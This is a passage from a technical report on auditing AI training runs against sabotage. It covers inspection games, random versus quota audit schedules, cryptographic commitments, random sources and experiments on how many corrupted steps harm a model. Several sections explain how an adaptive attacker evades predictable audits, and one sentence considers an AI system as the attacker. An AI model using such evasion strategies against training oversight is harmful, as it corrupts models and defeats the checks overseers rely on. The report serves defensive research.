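The defender can remove a suspected group in the meantime. *Gemini 2.5* describes a system that drops a failed block of chips and continues at about 97% of normal throughput. The interruption lasts tens of seconds, down from ten minutes or more. The reference run would keep 63 of its 64 groups, or 98.4% of its capacity. The defender would have to record the removal, because later replays must average the same 63 gradients.

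A confirmed mismatch may not be sabotage, because a random audit might catch one of the roughly three hardware incidents expected during the reference run. The defender can deal with a hardware fault by replacing the chip and discarding the affected steps, but first has to rule out tampering.

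## What makes an audit unpredictable to an adaptive attacker

The detection odds for random audits apply when the attacker can't predict which steps the defender will check. Over weeks of training, an adaptive attacker may learn the audit rate, every step audited so far and the result of each audit. This doesn't help the attacker predict the next audit if the defender makes a separate random choice about whether to check each step, and does so only after the step's result can no longer be changed.

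### Why past audits don't help

Suppose that every training step follows this order:

1. The attacker, who knows the scheme and its whole history, decides whether and how to corrupt the step.
2. The chips finish the step and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the results, so nobody can change them later without the defender noticing.
3. The defender draws a random number between 0 and 1, independently of everything that has happened so far, and audits the step if the number is below q.

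Whatever rule the attacker uses to choose steps, the chance that k corrupted steps all escape is then (1 − q)^k.

The attacker may wait ten steps or 50,000 before corrupting one, but the audit draw doesn't depend on the wait, so the first corrupted step escapes with probability 1 − q. If it escapes, the attacker can use that knowledge to choose the second step to corrupt. The new draw doesn't depend on the old one or on the attacker's reasons, so the second step also escapes with probability 1 − q. Multiplying these probabilities gives a (1 − q)^k chance that all k corrupted steps escape.

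By the same argument, if an audit recognises corruption with probability at least c, whatever happened earlier, the chance of escape is at most (1 − qc)^k. If the audit rate varies but never falls below some minimum, this bound holds with that minimum in place of q.

Liu and Sharma (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Training Witnesses* for a system that records the state of training before and after every update and then randomly selects which updates to check. When they altered training data and checked 1% of updates, the measured detection rates matched the predicted ones almost exactly. The detection rate they can prove for the worst case is much lower than 1% per corrupted update, because they record the weights in a compressed form that can miss some changes. This makes c low in the formula. Exact replays and full cryptographic fingerprints would avoid this problem.

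### Quotas and regular schedules

A defender with a fixed budget might prefer to audit exactly 1,000 of the reference run's 100,000 steps. If the attacker can count the audits, however, the remaining steps are safe to corrupt once the thousandth has taken place. With n audits among N steps, the average number left over is

(N − n)/(n + 1)

or about 99 steps here. There is a 37% chance that at least 100 are left.

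An attacker who needs 100 corrupted steps also has a 37% chance of success against separate draws at q = 1%, but the defender catches them in the other 63% of cases. With a visible quota, the attacker can wait until the quota runs out and give up if too few steps remain, so the defender never catches them.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses this situation, building on earlier work by Dresher and Maschler. An inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count them. If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the other party obeys the rules while any visits remain and starts violating them when the visits run out.

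Small quotas leave more of the run exposed. Nguyen and colleagues replayed ten segments of each training run. If a trainer saw the draws as they happened, an average of one eleventh of the run would remain after the last one. They acknowledge this weakness and say their detection formula holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run. In the reference run, a visible quota of ten 100-step intervals would leave an average of 9,000 steps, or about two days of training, after the last check.

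*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows how much it matters whether an operator can see an inspection take place. An inspector visits a nuclear or chemical facility once during the year and again at the end, and neither visit can miss a violation. If the operator can see the first visit, a well-timed violation lasts half a year before the inspector finds it. If the operator can't see it, random timing reduces the average to 0.37 years.

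Separate draws avoid the problem, but they make the number of audits vary. At q = 1%, the reference run would have between about 940 and 1,060 audits in 95% of cases, so the defender needs only a little spare capacity. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency, with a public randomisation device, instead of a fixed number of inspections.

A regular schedule is worse than a quota. If the defender audits every hundredth step, sabotage in the other 99% of steps has no chance of being detected. Starting at a random step helps only until the attacker sees the first audit. Auditing one random step in each block of 100 creates a quota of one that renews every 33 minutes. If the attacker can see the audit, the steps left in the block after it are safe to sabotage, about 50 on average.

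### Audit rates that respond to the run

The loss-dependent audit rate that Gupta and Vaidya suggest comes from a formula, which the coordinator recalculates at each step. It chooses the q that minimises

(1 − λ) × (share of computation wasted)² + λ × (chance of a faulty update)²

where λ = 1 − e^(−loss). When the loss is high, λ is close to 1 and avoiding faulty updates takes priority. When the loss is low, saving computation matters more. If there is one bad worker and it tampers with a fraction p of steps, the best rate works out as

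q = λp² / (λp² + (4/9)(1 − λ))

A language model's loss typically starts around 11 and can fall to around 2. The table shows what the formula would give over that range.

| Loss | Audit rate if p = 10% | Audit rate if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.43% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.14% |

An attacker has a reason to wait until late in training, when the defender is less likely to catch a corrupted step. With p = 1%, the chance of catching one falls from 93% early in training to 0.14% later. At 0.14%, the attacker would corrupt about 700 steps on average before the defender caught one.

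The formula also gives attackers a reason to tamper less often. If the defender estimates p correctly, an attacker who tampers with 10% of steps at a loss of 2 has a 13% chance of detection per corrupted step, while one who tampers with 1% has a 0.14% chance. With a constant audit rate, both would face the same chance per corrupted step.

The attacker may also influence the loss by submitting corrupt gradients, which change the model. Gupta and Vaidya suggest that workers could calculate the loss to save the coordinator time, but a bad worker could then misreport it. Gupta and Vaidya recommend discarding the most extreme reports before averaging, which limits a bad worker's influence but doesn't remove it. A defender can still raise the audit rate when measurements look suspicious, as long as no measurement can lower it below a fixed minimum.

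### Fixing the results before the draw

The defender needs a record of each group's computation that nobody can alter after the draw. In the reference run, each step produces 64 gradient fingerprints of 32 bytes each. The system can combine these in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. Changing any gradient would change the root.

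The roots for the whole run take up only 3.2 MB. To prove later that a gradient was in the original set, the system needs that gradient's fingerprint and six others from the tree. Su and colleagues use such roots to stop a provider from changing the saved states after it learns which intervals the auditors have chosen. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the trainer also posts a fingerprint of the weights at every stage before the verifiers agree on which stages to check.

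The recorded gradient must also be the one that training used. In Gorbunov and colleagues' system, the machines that average the gradients check each section they receive against the fingerprint its sender has already published. Without a check like this, a group could record a correct gradient and contribute a different one.

The system has to take these fingerprints at every step because any of them might be needed later. For a model with 2 billion parameters, Liu and Sharma's system made training steps up to 1.19 times as long, which reduced throughput by up to 16%. That includes replaying 1% of the updates. The overhead could be quite different for a model as large as the one in the reference run.

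### A random source that nobody can steer

The simplest random source is a separate machine that secretly draws which training steps to recompute, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. A publicly verifiable source lets them confirm that nobody picked the steps by hand.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using a value that doesn't exist until after the trainer has recorded the results, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public blockchain. The chips would have to keep the starting weights until that value appeared. If a new value appeared every ten minutes, they would hold the weights for 30 steps, which would take about 6 GB per chip in the reference run.

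In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, the machines generate the random number together, using a method based on coin tossing between people who don't trust each other. Each machine commits to a secret random number by publishing its fingerprint. The machines then reveal their numbers and combine them. One honest machine is enough to make the result unpredictable, but the rules must penalise any machine that refuses to reveal its number. Otherwise, an attacker could cancel an unwelcome draw by refusing.

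In Liu and Sharma's design, a protected program next to the training software calculates each draw from the recorded results and a value unique to the run. They assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify this program. A defender who owns the cluster could depend less on this assumption by running the program on separately administered hardware.

### Making audited work look ordinary

Avenhaus describes ticket inspections on Munich's public transport that were meant to be random but were not in practice. The system checked about as many passengers as the theory recommended, but the fines covered only about half the inspectors' costs, partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

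Drawing the training steps to audit only after their results are fixed removes most of this risk, because any sign of an audit then comes too late to affect the original work. The system must still treat every step the same way until the draw, so it keeps the starting weights of every step.

If another training group performs the replay, the request should also look like a normal share of a step, with the same program, channel and amount of data. If the defender can't arrange this, the replay should run on machines outside the training cluster.

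### Protecting the audit results

An audit has no value if the attacker can change its result or suppress its report. The auditor must therefore be as separate from the training staff as the second site described earlier, and its reports should go to people the staff can't overrule.

Each step the system randomly chooses to audit should have a deadline for its result. If no result arrives in time, the defender should treat the audit as failed. Otherwise, a missing report would look the same as a clean one.

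Liu and Sharma's system makes each record depend on the one before and replaces its signing key after every step. Someone who steals the current key can't use it to recreate earlier keys, which makes it hard to rewrite the history of the run. Auditors who check the same work can publish fingerprints of their verdicts before revealing the verdicts, as in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, so that none can copy another's answer.

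The defender must also keep everything the replay needs until the audit is complete. With one reserve group, an audit of the reference run takes 41 minutes on average, but the queue can be much longer at times. If any of this evidence disappears before the audit is complete, the audit should count as failed.

Restarts need special care because they discard work that the defender may not have audited yet. Liu and Sharma allow one attempt per registered run and reject any run that the trainer abandons. They argue that at a 1% audit rate, an attacker would otherwise need 100 full training runs on average to get one past the checks. The true number depends on how many steps the attacker corrupts. For k steps, it is

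1/(1 − q)^k

which is only 2.7 runs when k = 100, so the rule is more important than their estimate suggests.

A large production run can't follow that rule literally. The reference run has a hardware failure nearly every five hours, so it would restart more than 100 times. Its defender should instead keep the records and draws for discarded steps, complete the pending audits, and have someone review the cause of each restart.

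### The rate at which an attack stops paying

Game theorists have studied how often to inspect since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on verifying treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. Their common assumption is that the inspected party will break the rules if it expects to gain.

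Ticket inspection is the simplest case. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket if the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine is more than the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors need to check just over 5% of passengers.

For sabotage, let G be the attacker's gain if the attack succeeds and L the loss if the defender catches it. Let D be the probability of detection. The attacker expects to gain

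(1 − D)G − DL

This is negative when

D > G/(G + L)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control treaties. If the attack needs k corrupted steps and audits recognise all corruption, then D = 1 − (1 − q)^k. The attack therefore stops paying when

q > 1 − (L/(G + L))^(1/k)

Suppose someone offers an employee $2 million to sabotage the reference run, and the employee would lose $8 million in earnings and legal penalties if caught. To deter the employee, the defender needs a detection probability above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the sabotage needs 100 corrupted steps, auditing 0.22% of all steps is enough. This means about 220 audits, which would take the whole cluster about 74 minutes. If the sabotage needs only one corrupted step, the defender has to audit 20% of all steps.

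| Attacker's loss if caught, compared with the gain | Detection probability needed | Audit rate, k = 1 | Audit rate, k = 10 | Audit rate, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the gain | 20% | 20% | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.69% |
| One ninth of the gain | 90% | 90% | 21% | 2.3% |
| One ninety-ninth of the gain | 99% | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |

False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. In Avenhaus's model, the honest party also has an expected loss, equal to the probability of a false alarm multiplied by its cost. If the employee had a 5% chance of a wrongful accusation costing $4 million, honest work would carry an expected loss of $200,000. The detection probability needed for deterrence would then rise from 20% to 22%.

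Announcing the audit rate can help the defender. In von Stengel's game, when the inspector doesn't commit to a strategy, the other party sometimes breaks the rules even while the inspector has inspections left. A credible public commitment to the same inspection probabilities stops this. A defender can also publish the audit rate q and the method of drawing audits, as long as the individual draws remain unpredictable.

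### When the attacker doesn't mind discovery

These calculations apply only to someone who would lose something if caught, such as an employee or the outside computer owners in *INTELLECT-2*. An intruder working for a foreign government may lose very little, and it is unclear what an AI system would count as a loss. As L, the loss from being caught, approaches zero, the detection probability needed for deterrence approaches 100%.

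The chance of detection doesn't depend on the attacker's motives. At q = 1%, the defender has a 63% chance of catching an attack on 100 steps.

Prevention means keeping corrupt results out of the weights, and random audits do this poorly. At an audit rate of q = 1%, 99% of corrupted steps go through, even if the defender waits for each audit before updating the weights. To stop all of them, the defender has to check every step before the update. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can undo the damage later, but only within the training run. It doesn't repair copies of the model that have already been released or other models trained using it.

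### Uniform or weighted audit rates

If corruption would do more harm in some parts of training than in others, auditing every part at the same rate gives the most valuable targets no extra protection. Avenhaus notes that arms control inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain, and should also expect violations to be concentrated there.

Suppose an attack needs 100 corrupted steps within one period of the run. It is worth 10 units to the attacker in the last 10% of training but 1 unit earlier. With a uniform audit rate of 1%, the attack has a 37% chance of escaping detection in either period, so the attacker would choose the last 10% and expect to gain 3.7 units.

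The defender can do better by making the two periods equally attractive to the attacker. With the same total number of audits, this requires a rate of 3.0% in the last period and 0.77% before it. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.46 units in either period. If the defender moved all the audits to the last period, the attacker could corrupt earlier steps with no risk and gain 1 unit.

Weighting can make things worse if the defender misjudges which period matters. The last column of the table shows the results when the period worth 10 units is earlier in the run than the defender assumed.

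| Audit rate in the last 10% of steps | Audit rate in the other steps | Attacker's best expected gain if the defender is right | Attacker's best expected gain if the defender is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 3.0% | 0.77% | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0% | 1 | 10 |

The moderate weighting reduces the attacker's expected gain by a factor of eight if the defender is right about which periods are most vulnerable, and increases it by about a quarter if the defender is wrong. It is therefore a good choice if the defender has reasonable evidence about those periods, but a uniform rate is safer if the defender has little evidence.

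The defender should set the audit weights before training starts and tie them to step numbers, not to live measurements. An attacker who knows the schedule can then choose a period with a lower audit rate, but can't lower that rate further. If an attack spans several periods, its chance of escape is the product of 1 − q over all corrupted steps, where q is the audit rate at each step.

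## How many corrupted steps it takes to do harm

A 1% random audit would probably catch an attacker who corrupts hundreds of steps, but would almost certainly miss one who corrupts a single step. A low audit rate is therefore enough only if a few corrupted steps can't do lasting harm.

There is a plausible argument that a few corrupted steps can't do lasting harm unnoticed. Training makes many thousands of small corrections, so it absorbs small errors. A large error shows in the loss, and the operators then return to an earlier checkpoint. If both claims are true, an attacker who wants to do lasting harm unnoticed has to make small errors repeatedly, which random audits are good at catching.

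For accidental faults, measurements support the first claim fairly well and the second much less well. The experiments did not test either claim against errors deliberately chosen to do a particular kind of harm.

### Whether training absorbs small errors

Ma and colleagues trained a model the size of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps on each of 15 pairs of faulty and healthy machines. Each faulty machine held the whole model, so its errors weren't diluted by gradients from other machines. The loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, but their weights grew steadily further apart. One faulty machine made no errors until about step 450, and then its weights drifted too. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some made errors far more often than others. The researchers infer that an error only shifts the model slightly onto a different path, and that the shape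 of the loss surface then makes the paths diverge.

A model can end up with different weights and still perform about as well. The same team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six question-answering tasks. On one of them, CosmosQA, the model trained on a healthy machine got 90.8% of the questions right, and 14 of the 15 models trained on faulty machines got between 89.7% and 90.8%. Those 14 models gave different answers from the healthy machine's model on up to 6.2% of the questions, which is less than the 6.7% that changed when a healthy machine trained on the same data in a different order.

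In the experiment mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues introduced similar errors artificially, changing 10% of a model's values by 1% in one run and by 10% in another, over about 6,000 steps. If the altered values are of typical size, this shifts an array by about 0.3% or 3% of its length, so the larger change is not far from the 5% gradient error on the worst of Ma and colleagues' machines. The loss at first changed by less than 0.1. In the fault-injection runs described below, a rise of about 0.1 put models thousands of steps behind, but Zheng and colleagues don't give the size of their model, so it is hard to know how much a change of 0.1 mattered there.

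The clearest evidence on how many corrupted steps it takes to do harm comes from Altenbernd and colleagues. They trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps on one chip, varied the fault rate, and ran each setting with ten seeds. Without faults, the final loss was 4.30, give or take 0.006. The last column gives the chance that a 1% random audit would catch at least one corrupted step.

| Steps with a fault, out of 1,000 | Final loss | Chance of detection at q = 1% |
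|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 1% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 4.77 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 7.38 | 99.996% |

A single fault had no measurable effect on the final loss. Ten faults raised it by about five times the normal variation between seeds, and a 1% audit would miss all ten about 90% of the time. One faulty step in the middle of the run made no difference to the final loss, but nine in a row raised it to 4.35.

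The damage also lasted in longer runs of 10,000 steps, in which the researchers tested their trigger on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Each fault continued for one to five steps, and roughly 3% of all steps were corrupt. Without recomputation, the final loss was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than in the fault-free runs, which had reached the same level 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps.

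Most hardware faults probably do less damage than that. Tyagi and colleagues completed 7,664 training runs on models with 124 million and 355 million parameters, each using 16 chips with a simulated fault in one of them. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which was 28.54 without faults. Perplexity stayed normal when the faulty chip made errors in 0.1% to 1% of steps, and rose only when errors affected 5% of steps or more. Even a chip that erred in every step usually did little harm. With one 16-bit number format, such a chip led to a median perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or higher.

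The two sets of results differ at a fault rate of 1%. A rise of 0.03 in the loss raises perplexity by about 3%. Tyagi and colleagues would have noticed that, since their fault-free runs varied by at most 1%. The results probably differ because Altenbernd and colleagues picked an especially harmful fault and trained on a single chip, while Tyagi and colleagues simulated a wide range of faults and averaged the faulty chip's gradients with those of 15 healthy ones.

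It is also unclear how to apply these thresholds to a longer run. Ten corrupted steps out of 1,000 are 1% of the run. In the reference run, the equivalent could be the same number of steps, which a 1% audit would probably miss, or the same share, which is 1,000 steps and would almost certainly be caught. If the attacker only wants to waste training time, the share matters. If each fault wastes 30 to 40 steps, wasting a tenth of the reference run would take about 250 to 330 faults. At an average of three corrupted steps per fault, that is at least 750 corrupted steps, and a 1% audit would have a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one. A hidden change in behaviour might take far fewer corrupted steps, because it doesn't have to undo any progress.

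The settings operators choose also affect how much corruption a run can absorb. In later experiments at Amazon, researchers trained a 24-layer model for 5,000 steps on each of 12 faulty machines. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst final loss was only 0.17% above a healthy machine's. With ten times that learning rate, five machines did clearly worse than a healthy one, and on one machine training broke down completely. However, the higher rate produced a better model on healthy hardware, so operators have a reason to choose settings that make training less tolerant of errors.

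Most of the damage at the high learning rate happened early in training. When training continued from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 with the same settings, no machine did noticeably worse. Tyagi and colleagues likewise found that faults beginning at step 2,571 did more damage than faults beginning at step 5,142 or 7,713.

### Whether large errors show in the loss

The most severe errors are noticeable. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off gradient clipping, which caps the length of the combined gradient, a single corrupted gradient stopped the model from learning. On one of Ma and colleagues' machines, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model got every CosmosQA question wrong, so anyone who tested it would have noticed. On two other machines, the loss jumped in the middle of fine-tuning, but both models recovered and scored 90.3%.

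An error can do more harm early, when training is less stable, or late, when there is no time left to recover. The defender therefore has little basis for auditing one part of the run more heavily than another.

For less violent errors, the size of the jump in the loss is a poor guide to the lasting damage. Xia and colleagues corrupted 1% of the steps, or about eight to ten per run, in runs of about 800 and 950 steps on models with 135 million and 124 million parameters. The effects of the faults that caused the biggest jumps mostly faded, while the faults that left the largest difference in the loss at the end had caused only modest jumps. An operator who rolled back after every big jump would mostly be undoing errors from which training would have recovered anyway.

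The remaining differences in those runs were small, but very small errors can build up if they recur often enough. In a 1-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues altered ten numbers at a time, 813 times over 814 steps. The final loss rose by only 0.017, but the model's top choice for the next token differed from the fault-free model's about 6% of the time.

A normal loss doesn't guarantee a normal model either. Tyagi and colleagues tested some of their 355-million-parameter models that had either recovered from jumps in the loss or drifted without any visible change in it. Both kinds had near-normal perplexity but scored measurably lower than fault-free models on two tests of language understanding.

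Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose sabotage raised the loss by 5, a very large amount, on one token in 100,000 and changed nothing else. The average would rise by 0.00005, less than a hundredth of the variation between seeds in Altenbernd and colleagues' fault-free runs. The researchers in these studies could also compare each damaged run with a fault-free copy, which the operator of a production run would have only by doing the whole run twice.

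Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects the loss in only one step in 10,000 may contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices it. Skipping only the steps that look wrong may not be enough to save the run. In one of the Amazon experiments, a faulty machine sometimes produced invalid numbers. The researchers repeated the run and skipped every step in which this happened, but training still broke down after 1,500 steps.

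### Random errors and chosen errors

Accidental faults don't seem to do much lasting damage to a model's overall quality unless they are repeated. This doesn't establish a minimum number of corrupted steps for an attacker, because the errors in these experiments came from defective chips or from a random choice of what to alter.

A random error is very unlikely to do one particular kind of harm. In a model with n weights, an error in a random direction typically has about 1/√n of its length along any direction fixed in advance. With a trillion weights, that is one millionth. A deliberate error could have its whole length along the chosen direction, which would move the model about a million times as far that way as a random error of the same size. Real hardware faults aren't spread evenly over all directions, so the true factor could be quite different. But this difference in aim explains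 why thousands of harmless random errors are weak evidence that a deliberate one would be harmless. Research on training with malicious workers also finds that chosen errors do more damage than random ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how many well-directed steps it takes to change a model's behavior. Ma and colleagues raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 56% to 91% on CosmosQA, where one pass through the training questions takes about 790 steps, and from 75% to 84% on OpenbookQA, where one pass takes about 370. If an attacker needed 370 corrupted steps, a random audit of 1% of steps would have a 98% chance of catching at least one of them.

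However, an attacker may need fewer steps than the fine-tuning experiments used, because fine-tuning deliberately uses small updates. Gradient clipping and triggered checks limit how large a corrupted update can be. The defender most needs to know how much harm one step can do within those limits, but the experiments don't show this.

The experiments were also much smaller than the reference run, which trains a trillion parameters for 100,000 steps. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained for 2,500 steps. A larger model might be more robust, but some evidence suggests it could be less robust. One faulty machine at Amazon trained two smaller models without trouble and then produced invalid numbers when it trained a model with wider layers.

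### The audit rate for each possible answer

Let K be the number of corrupted steps an attacker needs to do harm. The table applies the detection formula for separate draws and also shows how much work the 95% rate would repeat in the reference run.

| Corrupted steps needed (K) | Audit rate for a 50% chance | Audit rate for a 95% chance | Steps repeated at the 95% rate | Chip-hours at the 95% rate |
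|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 95,000 | 5.3 million |
| 100 | 0.69% | 3.0% | 2,950 | 164,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0069% | 0.030% | 30 | 1,700 |

If it takes 10,000 corrupted steps to do harm, the whole cluster could finish the audits in ten minutes. If it takes 100, the audits would take about 16 hours. If it takes only one, the defender has to repeat nearly the entire run and may as well repeat all of it.

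The defender has to choose a rate without knowing K, and the evidence above leaves a wide range open. As an illustration, suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that harm takes one step, a 30% chance that it takes 100 and a 60% chance that it takes 10,000. Averaging the detection odds over these cases gives:

| Audit rate | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 58% |
| 1% | 79% |
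| 3% | 89% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% |

Raising the rate from 1% to 3% adds ten percentage points. A further increase to 10% adds only two, despite requiring more than three times as much extra computation, because almost all the risk remaining at 3% comes from attacks that need a single step.
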